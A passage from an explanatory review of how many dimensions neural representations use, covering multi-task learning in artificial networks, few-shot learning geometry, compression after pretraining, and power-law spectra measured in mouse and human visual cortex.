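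The team also increased the number of hidden variables. Readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. The improvement was gradual for recurrent networks with many variables. Readouts from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, were almost perfect as soon as the number of tasks matched the number of variables.

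In all these experiments, the network had to answer every task for every stimulus, whereas an animal usually does one task at a time. Vafidis and colleagues consider this difference important because networks that switch between tasks according to context typically don't develop such orderly representations.

### A ceiling on the number of dimensions

If D tasks are enough to recover D variables, further tasks about the same variables should add little. For example, Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 24 tasks with only two hidden variables, and its activity settled onto a two-dimensional sheet. Three principal components held about 85 per cent of the variance. However the variance was divided among the components, the effective dimensionality can't have been above about 4.2, in a network with 64 units and 24 outputs.

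The same ceiling appears in the correct answers themselves. Suppose the stimuli are spread evenly in all directions around the centre of a plane, and each task asks which side of a line through the centre a stimulus is on. If the lines are evenly spaced in angle and we treat the N answers (+1 or −1) as the activity of N units, their effective dimensionality is exactly 3N²/(N² + 2).

| Number of tasks | Effective dimensionality of the answers |
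|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 2.94 |
| 24 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 |

The effective dimensionality exceeds 2 only because each task's answer jumps from one value to the other at a boundary. If the answer were instead the distance from the task's line, the effective dimensionality would be exactly 2 with two or more tasks.

The number of dimensions depends on how many different variables the tasks involve, as with the redundant outputs that Rangamani and Unal tested. Vafidis and colleagues make the related point that in a world with many hidden variables, the richness of the tasks determines how finely a network has to describe that world.

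The ceiling also depends on the tasks being simple functions of the hidden variables. Suppose we divide a square into a ten-by-ten grid and ask, for each cell, whether the stimulus is inside it. There are still only two hidden variables, but if the cells are equally likely, the 100 answers have an effective dimensionality of 99, the same as a fully collapsed network with 100 categories. This code is not abstract, because a readout trained to tell left from right in the top half of the grid would learn nothing about the cells in the bottom half.

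Vafidis and colleagues prove their theorem for flat boundaries and extend it to boundaries that curve only gently compared with the noise. The grid is far outside that range. So training on many tasks could produce a few dimensions or a great many, even for the same stimuli.

### Variables with categories

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) extended the idea to hidden variables that are categories instead of quantities. Its networks had a layer of units arranged in groups, and only the unit with the strongest input in each group could be active. Circuits with this kind of competition are thought to be common in the cerebral cortex.

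Their stimuli had five hidden variables with five categories each, and the layer had five groups of five units. They proved that if such a network solves enough suitable tasks perfectly, each group must represent one variable and each unit in it one category. Their proof requires at least 25 tasks, one for each category.

To find out how many tasks networks need in practice, researchers trained sets of five networks on 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 tasks. No network trained on 15 or fewer tasks solved them perfectly. Three of the five did with 20 tasks, two with 25 and three with 30, and all eight had recovered every category of every variable.

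The geometry of the code plausibly explains the success with 20 tasks. Exactly one of the five units in each group is active, so the activity of any four determines the fifth. The code therefore has 5 × 4 = 20 independent directions, and 20 suitable tasks are enough to determine it. If all the categories are equally common, its effective dimensionality is also 20. An abstract code for five continuous variables needs only five dimensions, so the maximum dimensionality depends on the kind of variables as well as their number.

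This experiment doesn't show that the number of dimensions grows as tasks are added. In every network, the layer had 25 units, five of them active, and Gutheil and colleagues measured whether the layer recovered the variables, not how its activity spread. Networks trained on fewer than 20 tasks also failed to solve them perfectly, even when there was only one, so it remains unclear what a perfect solution to a few tasks would have preserved.

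The recovered code was useful for new tasks. In a larger version with 50 training tasks, Gutheil and colleagues trained a small network on a new classification task using 100 examples of the code. It scored 0.993 on new examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar network trained directly on 4,400 examples of the scrambled input scored 0.973. They did not compare the code with the representation of a single-task network, which would have been more informative.

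### More agreement between networks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), the hidden variables are the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers were trained on up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another. The training data identified each city only by an arbitrary number and never included the coordinates.

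Training on different single tasks produced very differently shaped representations. In plots of the leading principal components, the cities formed threads after training on distances, a two-dimensional sheet after training on angles, and separate clusters after training on compass directions. A linear readout could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these representations, so training on one task didn't necessarily remove either coordinate. This may be because each answer depends on both coordinates of every city involved.

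Park then compared networks using centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when two networks represent the same pairs of cities as similar. Networks trained on more tasks had more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. In the upper layers, the average score levelled off at about 0.85 for networks trained on two or three tasks each. Every network processed 42 million training examples in total, so the multi-task networks did not train for longer, but they trained on more distinct examples because each task had its own one million examples.

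Networks can agree more without using more dimensions. If two networks both represent only longitude, they agree perfectly with one dimension each. If one represents only longitude and the other only latitude, and these variables are uncorrelated, their agreement is zero, though each network still has one dimension. Two networks that both represent longitude and latitude equally strongly also agree perfectly, but with two dimensions each. The rise in agreement therefore fits the idea that extra tasks push networks towards the same hidden variables, but it doesn't show how many dimensions they use.

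The network trained on all seven tasks gives a better hint. A plot of its leading principal components looked like a map of the world, so the two coordinates dominated its representation even with seven tasks.

Training on many tasks can produce a common representation without ensuring that later learning will use it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and continued training the seven-task network on pairs of tasks that involved them. The network placed the new cities roughly where they belonged on its shared map unless one of the two tasks was distance. In that case, a readout fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much. The network had apparently stored them along directions that its other tasks did not use.

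### When tasks interfere

The tasks in these experiments were about the same simple world, so one representation could serve them all. Tasks that have less in common can interfere with one another. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single UniZero model on eight Atari games. UniZero learns to predict how a game will unfold and plans ahead. The model quickly mastered simple games such as Pong, but on harder ones such as Seaquest its performance improved at first and then collapsed. At about the same time, the effective rank of its features fell markedly and many more of its units became inactive.

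Pu and colleagues blame conflicts between the games. An update to the shared weights that helps with one game can undo progress on another, and the simpler games tended to dominate. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, one UniZero network averaged 0.31 across 26 games, compared with 0.38 for 26 separate networks. A redesigned version that can send different inputs through different parts of the network averaged 0.39.

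This result is a counterexample to the claim that training on more tasks always adds dimensions. It doesn't show that a network can perform many tasks well with few dimensions, because the rank fell while the network was failing at some of them. Each game also has its own images and rules, so adding a game changes the inputs as well as the number of tasks.

### Adapter rank and representation rank

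Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, froze the weights of the language model BERT and trained small additions called adapters on eight standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. When all eight tasks shared an adapter, the average score was 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64, a difference well within the margin of error. This does not necessarily mean that eight tasks need only two dimensions.

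However, a representation can have many more dimensions than the adapter's rank. An adapter replaces a layer's frozen weight matrix W with W + BA, where A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B spreads those numbers over the layer's outputs. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change to the layer can have, but W still passes on everything it did before. BERT's layers have 768 units, so a representation could have hundreds of dimensions with an adapter of rank 2. The flat scores show that a larger shared change brought no benefit, but they don't measure how many dimensions the tasks need.

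Giving each task its own adapter helped more than raising the rank. At a total rank of 8, eight private adapters of rank 1 scored 0.720, compared with 0.712 for a shared adapter of rank 8. Raising the total rank to 64 increased the private adapters' score to 0.730. Khan found a larger difference when the tasks were to detect twelve emotions in the same texts. A shared adapter scored 0.744 at rank 4 and 0.682 at rank 32, though the second figure is very uncertain. Separate adapters for groups of similar emotions scored between 0.80 and 0.82 at every total rank from 8 upwards.

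Khan explains the results with a limit on how much a shared representation can reveal about all its tasks:

total information about the labels ≤ capacity of the representation + redundancy of the labels

The total on the left counts the information about each label separately, and redundancy measures how much the labels overlap. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no labels, each worth one bit. If they are unrelated, their redundancy is zero, and a representation with a capacity of four bits can provide at most half a bit per label on average. If all eight are copies of one another, their redundancy is seven bits, and a capacity of one bit is enough to represent them all.

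The capacity a network needs therefore grows with the number of unrelated tasks rather than the total number of tasks, much as the number of dimensions did in the experiments with hidden variables. But the limit applies to bits, and one dimension can carry many bits. A single unit that can reliably take 256 different values carries eight bits, enough for all eight unrelated labels. A linear readout could not extract most of those labels from that unit, so a network that has to produce them through linear readouts needs more dimensions than the information limit requires.

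## How many dimensions are best when later tasks are unknown?

The experiments on multiple tasks included every task in training. An animal, or a network that other people will reuse, has to form its representation before the later tasks are known, then learn each new task from however many examples are available. More dimensions make more tasks possible but can make each one harder to learn.

### What separability costs

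A linear readout has one weight per dimension, so extra dimensions give it more freedom. Twenty conditions at random positions can each be labelled yes or no in 1,048,576 ways overall. By a classical counting argument, a noise-free readout without a threshold can produce about 1 per cent of these labellings in 5 dimensions, exactly half in 10, about 99 per cent in 15 and all of them in 20. So a high shattering dimensionality requires many dimensions when there are many conditions.

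The same freedom lets a readout fit chance patterns. In 20 dimensions, it can fit 20 examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

The readout also fits noise in its labels, as in the ten-feature example. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derive how much error noisy labels add when a least-squares readout of m dimensions learns from n examples. If the noise has variance σ², the added error is about

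σ² m/(n − m) when m is below n, and σ² n/(m − n) when m is above n

With 200 examples, the added error is 11 per cent of the noise variance for 20 dimensions, 100 per cent for 100 and 1,900 per cent for 190. It falls back to 11 per cent for 2,000 dimensions, but 200 examples can determine only 200 of the 2,000 weight directions. If the useful signal is spread evenly across all 2,000, the readout misses nine tenths of it.

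So far each condition has been a single point. A category such as "dog" is a cloud of points, because photographs of dogs differ, and the cloud has its own number of dimensions. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, review a theory of how many categories a readout can sort into two arbitrary groups. For large clouds with many dimensions, the limit is roughly

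number of categories ≈ N (1 + 1/R²) / D

where N is the number of neurons, R is the radius of each cloud relative to the spacing between clouds, and D is the number of dimensions within each cloud. With 1,000 neurons and R = 1, the limit is about 100 categories if D is 20 and about 50 if D is 40. The theory assumes that the clouds have unrelated positions and orientations in the space of all N neurons. So separability improves when different categories spread over more dimensions, and gets worse when the images within each category do.

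### Learning a new category from a few examples

Dimensions within a category can still help with learning a new category. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, analysed a simple learner that sees m examples of each of two new categories, a and b, and averages the activity for each category into a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the category with the nearer prototype. The representation doesn't change.

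The probability of misclassifying an image from category a is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

SNR = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(m Dₐ) + O_b/m + Oₐ]

- S is the signal, the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by Rₐ². Here Rₐ² is the mean squared distance of category a's images from their own centre, and R_b² is the same for category b.
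- (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m is a bias that arises because a small sample gives a poorer estimate of the centre of a larger cloud. If b has half the variance of a and S is 0.5, the bias cancels the signal when m = 1, and accuracy on category a is at chance.
- Dₐ is the effective dimensionality of category a's cloud, not of the whole representation.
- Oₐ and O_b are the overlaps between signal and noise. Each is S times the share of that category's variance that lies along the line between the two centres.

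Suppose the clouds are equally large, S is 0.5, and 2 per cent of each cloud's variance lies along the line between the centres, so both overlaps are 0.01. With one example and 12 dimensions, the SNR is 0.25/√(0.083 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.78, and the error is 22 per cent. The table compares this result with the one for 35 dimensions.

| Examples per category | Error with D = 12 | Error with D = 35 |
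|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 13% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

These two values of D are close to Sorscher and colleagues' estimates for a late stage of the macaque visual system (12) and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (35). But the calculation varies only D, so it doesn't compare the two systems themselves.

High dimension helps because it makes the distances between images more consistent, an effect called concentration. A test image and a training example of the same category each differ from the category's centre in their own direction. With few dimensions, these two directions often happen to be similar or opposite, so the distance between the two images varies a lot from pair to pair. With many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the distance is nearly the same for every pair. In the example above,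 the squared distance from the test image to a training example is on average 0.5 larger for the wrong category than for the right one, in units of the cloud's variance. Chance alignment with the right category's example shifts this difference by about 2/√D, which is 0.58 for 12 dimensions and 0.34 for 35. Averaging over many examples removes the same noise, so the advantage of high dimension shrinks further down the table.

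Extra dimensions can reduce noise or add to it, depending on whether the total variance stays the same. The table assumes that a fixed amount of variation within each category spreads over more directions. If we instead add 23 new directions to the 12-dimensional cloud, each as noisy as the existing ones, the total variance nearly triples and S drops from 0.5 to 0.17. With one example, the error then rises from 22 to 31 per cent, though D is again 35. We therefore can't tell which of two representations learns faster from the number of dimensions alone, without also measuring the size of the clouds and the distance between them.

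The size of the clouds also connects this theory to neural collapse. For equally large clouds, S is the reciprocal of the ratio V that Galanti and colleagues used to measure collapse. As a category shrinks towards a single point, S grows without limit, and the number of directions in which the category varies hardly matters. In trained networks, Sorscher and colleagues found that the signal rose sharply in the last few layers while the dimension fell. They suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two. Accuracy on new categories improved steadily with the number of categories used in training.

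The formula closely predicted errors for new ImageNet categories in the network and for recordings from macaque visual cortex. But it combines four quantities, so its accuracy doesn't show that dimension is the one that matters in practice. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to a large fMRI dataset. They found that differences in accuracy between regions of human visual cortex came from the distance between category centres, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from dimension.

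The advantage also depends on the learning rule, because a high-dimensional representation can require few examples with one rule and many with another. Instead of averaging examples into prototypes, a learner could store every example and copy the label of the nearest one. Sorscher and colleagues show that the number of examples this rule needs to beat prototypes grows exponentially with the dimension. When they kept only the leading principal components of the ResNet-50's clouds, the rule matched prototypes at roughly 7 examples with 20 components and 55 with 40.

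Sorscher and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning new categories quickly, which favours many dimensions within each category, and storing many familiar categories, which favours few dimensions. They leave open how neural circuits should balance the two.

### How many components to keep after pretraining

The few-shot theory takes a representation as given. Njaradi and colleagues ask how many dimensions it should have when a learner builds it from unlabelled data and then uses it for a labelled task. In pretraining, their model finds the principal components of unlabelled p-dimensional inputs and keeps the top m. It then fits a least-squares readout of those m components to n labelled examples, which is linear probing, as in the transfer experiments. The representation's dimension here is m, not its effective dimensionality.

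The inputs vary strongly along one direction and equally weakly along all the others. The correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The simplest case has unlimited pretraining data, so the first principal component is exactly the strong direction. If there are also more labels than retained components, the formulas of Njaradi and colleagues reduce to

error = (σ² + missed signal) / (1 − m/n)

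The missed signal is the part of the task that depends on discarded directions. Keeping more components reduces the missed signal, but it also reduces the denominator, which raises the error. The table shows an example with 1,000 input dimensions, where the noise variance and the sum of the squared task weights are both 1. One task is aligned with the strong direction, which carries 90 per cent of its squared weights, and another has no weight on that direction. The values are errors on new examples, and 1 is the unavoidable minimum.

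| Labelled examples | Keep 1 component, aligned task | Keep 1 component, unrelated task | Keep all 1,000, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 11,000 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 20,000 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

For the aligned task, keeping everything pays off only with more than 11,000 labels. For the unrelated task, 2,000 are enough. In general, the threshold is

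n > p [1 + 1/(SNR × (1 − r²))]

where SNR is now the sum of the squared task weights divided by the noise variance, and r² is the share of those squared weights on the strong direction. Cutting the noise variance to a tenth lowers the threshold for the aligned task from 11,000 to 2,000, because the small remaining part of the signal then becomes worth learning.

A randomly chosen task in 1,000 dimensions has, on average, only a thousandth of its squared weights on the strong direction, so a representation that is well aligned with one task can't be well aligned with all possible tasks. Compression will probably help if later tasks depend mostly on the directions that vary most, but if they could depend on any direction, discarding most directions hurts performance even with fairly few labels.

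Compression also requires enough unlabelled data to find the strong direction. If that direction has λ times the variance of every other direction, the first principal component contains no information about it until the number of unlabelled examples exceeds p/(λ − 1)², where p is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and λ = 2, this threshold is 1,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the squared cosine of the angle between the first component and the true direction reaches 0.82. If λ = 5, the threshold falls to about 63 examples.

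Njaradi and colleagues combine these effects to map how much compression is best for tasks aligned with the strong direction. When unlabelled and labelled data are both scarce, it is best to keep nearly all components, because the learner can't identify which ones are worth keeping. Strong compression works best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, but little compression is needed when labels are plentiful.

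The exact results assume that the inputs follow a bell curve with one strong direction, the task is linear, the representation stays fixed after pretraining, and the numbers of dimensions and examples are all large. In the simplest case, the best choice is always one component or all of them, which is an artefact of the single strong direction. When the team trained linear autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their input through a narrow middle layer) on data with a power-law spectrum, intermediate sizes were sometimes best.

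Tests on language models gave broadly similar results. Njaradi and colleagues used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining, and fitted readouts that judged whether film reviews were positive. With 2,000 labelled reviews, models with longer pretraining benefited from stronger compression. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising with the number of components retained. With only about 100, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to poor alignment between the task and the model's strongest components. Corrupting some of the training labels lowered the best number across nine language tasks, as the theory predicts for noisier data.

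This model uses principal component analysis, which discards directions that vary little, whereas training a single-task network on labels suppresses directions that don't help with the task. The model would therefore keep a high-variance feature even if no task needed it, and might discard a faint sign of pneumonia.

### When tasks share hidden variables

Principal components don't depend on what the tasks have in common. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) assume that all the tasks depend on the same hidden variables, such as the size, position and angle of an object. Each task splits the space of these variables in two with a randomly oriented flat boundary through the centre, much as in the experiments of Johnston and Fusi. The readout, which is almost the same as the prototype learner, weights each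 neuron by the difference between its average responses to the yes and no examples.

For n examples, the average error over all such tasks is

E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2n c² D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1]

D is the effective dimensionality of the whole population's activity. The term c measures how strongly the activity follows the hidden variables. The term f reaches its maximum of 1 when the variables lie along perpendicular directions with equal variance, and s is high when the noise lies outside those directions. More examples reduce the effect of c and D, but they can't make up for a low f or s.

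A small example shows why the best representation changes with the number of examples. Suppose three independent hidden variables have variances of 8, 1 and 1. Because the boundaries are random, the variable with variance 8 influences the labels most on average. One noise-free code copies these variances, and another gives all three variables equal variance. The formula applies strictly to large numbers of variables and neurons, but three variables are enough to show the pattern. The last column gives the effective dimensionality of the code with the lowest possible error.

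| Examples | Error, copied variances (D = 1.5) | Error, equal variances (D = 3) | D of the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 18% | 19% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 13% | 7% | 2.99 |

With one example, a learner can't tell how the two weaker variables affect the labels, so their activity mostly acts as noise. With 100 examples it can, but a code that compresses those variables makes their contribution too weak for this simple readout. Wakhloo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best variances. In the best code, a hidden variable with variance ω has a variance proportional to ω/(2nω + πT), where n is the number of examples and T is the sum of the hidden variables' variances. This is close to proportional to ω when n is small, and nearly the same for every variable when n is large. The number of hidden variables therefore limits the effective dimensionality of the best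 code, as it did in the multi-task experiments with flat boundaries.

In both this formula and the one from Sorscher and colleagues, a higher D reduces the error if nothing else changes. Their finding that high dimension is most useful when examples are scarce seems to contradict the result here because c changes too. In the example with three variables, doubling D from 1.5 to 3 halves c from 0.66 to 0.33, and the formula squares c, so c² falls to a quarter. The theories also differ in which dimensions they count. Sorscher and colleagues count those of irrelevant variation within a category, while the dimensions here carry the hidden variables themselves.

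Wakhloo and colleagues trained a network on 500 tasks that shared 40 hidden variables. In its ReLU layers, D rose and c fell during training, as they do in the best code when the number of examples grows. The 2026 version of the study, in *Nature Neuroscience*, adds recordings from rats learning to navigate a space. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) reports that these recordings also showed the predicted trends. But in The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain’s ability to generalize*, the neuroscientist Valeria Fascianelli, who wasn't involved in the study, cautions that dimensionality may shrink when an animal has to discover a hidden rule among many visual features. The theory doesn't cover that case, because every hidden variable matters for at least some of its tasks.

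### One fixed task or an open-ended set

For a single fixed task with one output, these theories favour few dimensions, but extra dimensions can do little harm when labelled data is plentiful. If all the task's weight lies on one direction, the model of Njaradi and colleagues does best with one component, however many labels there are. But with 100,000 labels, keeping all 1,000 components raises the error by only about 1 per cent.

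The predicted best number of dimensions for an open-ended set of tasks depends on what the tasks have in common. If they are simple functions of a few shared hidden variables, the best number is at most the number of variables, and may be well below it when each task has few examples. If new tasks keep adding new variables, the best number of dimensions should grow. If the tasks are arbitrary groupings with no shared structure, a linear readout needs nearly as many dimensions as there are conditions to tell apart.

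The theories therefore support the idea that a brain needs more dimensions than a network with one yes-or-no output, but they don't predict how many. Predicting the number would require knowing how many hidden variables matter in natural scenes, how noisy the neurons are, and how many examples an animal gets of each task.

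## How many dimensions does the visual cortex use?

The theories don't specify how many dimensions the visual cortex uses, so the number has to be measured from neural recordings. Published estimates range from about 40 to no limit. Researchers disagree partly about the brain itself, but more about which quantity to count and how to separate signal from noise.

### Ten thousand neurons in the mouse

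Most of the current debate goes back to a 2019 study by Stringer and colleagues. They showed mice about 2,800 natural photographs, twice each, while recording about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. To deal with noise, they introduced cross-validated principal component analysis, which counts only the variation that recurs when the animal sees the same photographs again. Ghosh and colleagues later applied this method to human brain scans.

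Stringer and colleagues plotted the resulting spectrum on logarithmic axes, fitted a straight line to components 11 to 500, and found an exponent α close to 1. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reran this procedure on all seven recordings and got an average α of 1.01.

Stringer and colleagues argued that a brain area would have an exponent α of 1 because this value is the best compromise between efficiency and smoothness. An efficient code spreads its variance evenly across dimensions, because neurons whose activity rises and falls together repeat the same information. Efficiency therefore favours a small α. But a useful code must also be smooth, so that similar images produce similar responses, and smoothness rules out an α below 1.

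The winding curve from the discussion of intrinsic dimension shows what goes wrong when α is too small. In that example, pairs of units respond to the angle of an object, the kth pair goes through k cycles per turn, and all the pairs have equal variance. Suppose instead that the variance of the kth pair is proportional to 1/k^α. The table gives the squared distance between the responses to two views one degree apart, as a percentage of the average squared distance for two randomly chosen views.

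| α | 1,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 47% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 99.6% |

When α = 2, the two views produce nearly the same response, however many pairs there are. When α is 1 or below, the fast-cycling pairs account for so much of the variance that the distance between the two responses keeps growing as pairs are added. As the number of pairs approaches infinity, the responses to two almost identical views become as far apart as the responses to two unrelated ones.

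A stricter definition of smoothness requires that, for small changes, halving the change in the image also halves the change in the response. On the ring, this requires an α above 3. If the images vary in d independent ways, the threshold is 1 + 2/d. The number of components up to a given fineness k grows as k^d, so with a larger d, the same decline with fineness is shallower when plotted against the component's rank. Natural images vary in so many ways that their threshold is very close to 1, and Stringer and colleagues found that α in mouse V1 is also very close to 1. They concluded that its code is about as efficient as a smooth code can be.

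*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys as well, using the same method. That analysis included only 166 neurons, and according to the paper, the exponent may not have converged.

The measured dimensionality also depends on whether trial-to-trial fluctuations are included. Averaging responses over repeated showings of an image, or multiplying the responses from one showing by those from another, keeps only the part of the activity that the image controls. Amin examined the remaining activity in eight recordings from mouse V1 made with moving gratings. The average responses to eight directions of movement had an effective dimensionality of 4 to 6, and with so few stimuli it could not have exceeded 7. The fluctuations around those averages had an effective dimensionality of 73 to 173.

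### A bend in the spectrum

Pospisil and Pillow found that cross-validated principal component analysis has its own bias. It removes noise from the variance along each component, but it chooses the components using signal and noise together. For example, if two directions have signal variances of 4 and 1 and noise variances of 0 and 6, their total variances are 4 and 7. The method therefore ranks the second direction first and lists the signal variances as 1 and 4, in the wrong order. More often, noise rotates the components instead of swapping them, which makes the listed variances more equal than the true ones and the fitted α too small.

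The old method consistently underestimated the exponent in simulated data with a known power law and realistic noise. It did worse when the signal and noise lay along unrelated directions.

Pospisil and Pillow instead estimate the moments of the spectrum rather than its individual components. The pth moment is the average of the eigenvalues after each is raised to the power p. The line and the ball from the earlier examples, with eigenvalues (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), both have a first moment of 1, but their second moments are 3 and 1. Enough moments determine the whole spectrum, and noisy responses to a limited set of images can provide unbiased estimates of them. Pospisil and Pillow then look for the spectrum whose moments match the estimates.

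No single power law matched the moments of the mouse data, but a "broken" power law matched them in all seven recordings. The variance falls slowly over roughly the first ten components, with an exponent of about 0.5, and then faster, with an exponent of about 1.2. Neither part has the exponent of 1 that the efficiency argument predicted. These exponents come from the 2024 preprint. The journal version, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in November 2025 as *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, keeps the broken power law and describes the representation as "substantially lower-dimensional" than earlier work had suggested.

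Whether the dimensionality is lower than under a single power law depends on the measure. By the preprint's figures, 357 components cover 75 per cent of the signal variance, whereas a single power law with α = 1 would need 902. But the effective dimensionality is 1.68 times higher than under the single power law. A calculation with rounded exponents and 10,000 components does not reproduce these averages exactly, but it shows how both can be true.

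| | One power law, α = 1 | Broken at the tenth component, 0.5 then 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first component | 10% | 6% |
| Share in the first 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Share in the first 100 | 53% | 64% |
| Components needed for 75% | about 870 | about 275 |
| Effective dimensionality | 58 | 78 |

The first ten components account for the same share of the variance in both cases. In the broken version, that share is spread more evenly among them, which raises the effective dimensionality because that measure is most sensitive to the largest eigenvalues. The remaining variance is concentrated in fewer components, so fewer are needed to reach 75 per cent of the total.

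The tail of the spectrum matters most for whether the effective dimensionality has a limit. With a tail exponent α of 1.2, it levels off at about 120 for these rounded figures, no matter how many neurons a researcher adds. With α = 1, it never levels off, but it grows so slowly that it would reach only about 126 with a million components. The two cases are therefore hard to distinguish by this measure at any realistic sample size.

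The moments also constrain the tail least. In the rounded example, the first ten components contribute 81 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and even more of the sums of higher powers. Estimates for the remaining thousands therefore depend mostly on the total variance and the assumption that one exponent describes them all. The bias in the older method seems well established, but the exact exponent of 1.2 is less certain.

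The new exponents undermine the claim that V1 sits exactly at the smoothness limit for images that vary in many ways. They are still consistent with a smooth code, since 1.2 is above that limit. Pospisil and Pillow add that the most efficient linear code has a flat spectrum, with its variance spread evenly, only when the input has little noise. When the input is noisy, the code averages over inputs and its spectrum falls steeply. Noise in the mouse's eyes and neurons might therefore explain the spectrum without any appeal to smoothness.

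The first ten components also had a signal-to-noise ratio that was on average 7.7 times that of a typical neuron, so another brain area could easily recover them. Some correspond to familiar properties of V1, such as a preference for edges at a certain orientation. Others, often including the strongest, respond to something in the photographs that standard models of V1 don't capture.

### Ten thousand photographs in people

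Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about people in the same month. They used the same scans as Ghosh and colleagues, from eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs. Their main analysis covered all the visually responsive cortex, or 12,000 to 18,000 voxels per person. (A voxel is the small block of tissue that is the unit of an fMRI scan.)

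Their method is stricter than the one Stringer and colleagues used. It finds directions along which the responses to two showings of the same photographs vary together, then checks whether the responses also vary together along those directions for photographs not used to find them. If a direction contains no signal, the expected result is zero.

The team also averaged the variances within bins instead of trying to detect components one at a time. The bins widened with rank, about three for every tenfold increase, so that signals too faint to detect individually could be detected together. The team found reliable signal across nearly four orders of magnitude of component rank, almost up to the number of photographs. In all eight people, the variances were consistent with a power law across this range. When the team shuffled the photographs' labels, the average signal vanished.

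From this, Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex is "ill-defined". Any single estimate, they warn, probably reflects the number of images and recording channels in the dataset and not a property of the brain. Amin's work on mice points the same way. Across 18 recordings, the rate at which effective dimensionality grew with added random stimuli varied from 0.11 to 0.75, and most of this variation reflected the size of the samples relative to the dimensionality of the activity. (These rates describe growth with sample size and are not comparable with α.)

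The warning holds for the number of components with detectable signal, which is what "unbounded" describes here. That number reached the thousands and kept growing with the number of photographs. The warning applies less well to effective dimensionality, which depends on how evenly the signal is spread across components. The fitted exponent was about 1.6, and a power law that steep has an effective dimensionality of about 4.5, whether it has ten thousand components or infinitely many. That figure is probably too low, because errors in estimating the weaker directions reduce the signal that survives on new photographs, which steepens the curve.

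The difference between the human exponent (1.6) and the mouse exponent (about 1) probably doesn't matter, since the methods differ and Gauthaman and colleagues advise against comparing the two. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, avoids this problem by applying the stricter method to both species. It reports a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in each, although the mouse data came from single neurons and the human data from voxels containing about 100,000 neurons each.

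That doesn't settle the dispute about the bend in the mouse spectrum. With three bins per tenfold range, the first ten components supply only about three points, so a change in slope there could be hard to see. Gauthaman and colleagues also leave open whether another slowly falling curve, such as a lognormal distribution, would fit the human data as well.

### Dimensions that people share

Two people could have the same spectrum but use their dimensions for different things. Gauthaman and colleagues tested this with 766 photographs that all eight participants had seen at least twice. They used some of the photographs to rotate one person's response space to match another's, then tested the match on the rest. Reliable shared signal extended over slightly more than two orders of magnitude, about as far as could be measured with 766 photographs. The share of variance specific to one person increased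 gradually with rank.

When the team lined up the two brains by anatomy alone, without the rotation, they detected only about ten shared dimensions. These are broad patterns that lie in similar places in everyone's brain. The finer dimensions exist in everyone tested, but the voxels that express them differ from person to person.

Representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare two brains, measures whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. When Gauthaman and colleagues cut one person's data down to the first ten principal components, this score barely changed. The method therefore can't show whether the visual code uses ten dimensions or thousands, which helps to explain why researchers could see the code as low-dimensional for so long.

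However, the shared dimensions are linear, and Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that a curved surface with fewer intrinsic dimensions could underlie them, as with the winding curve.

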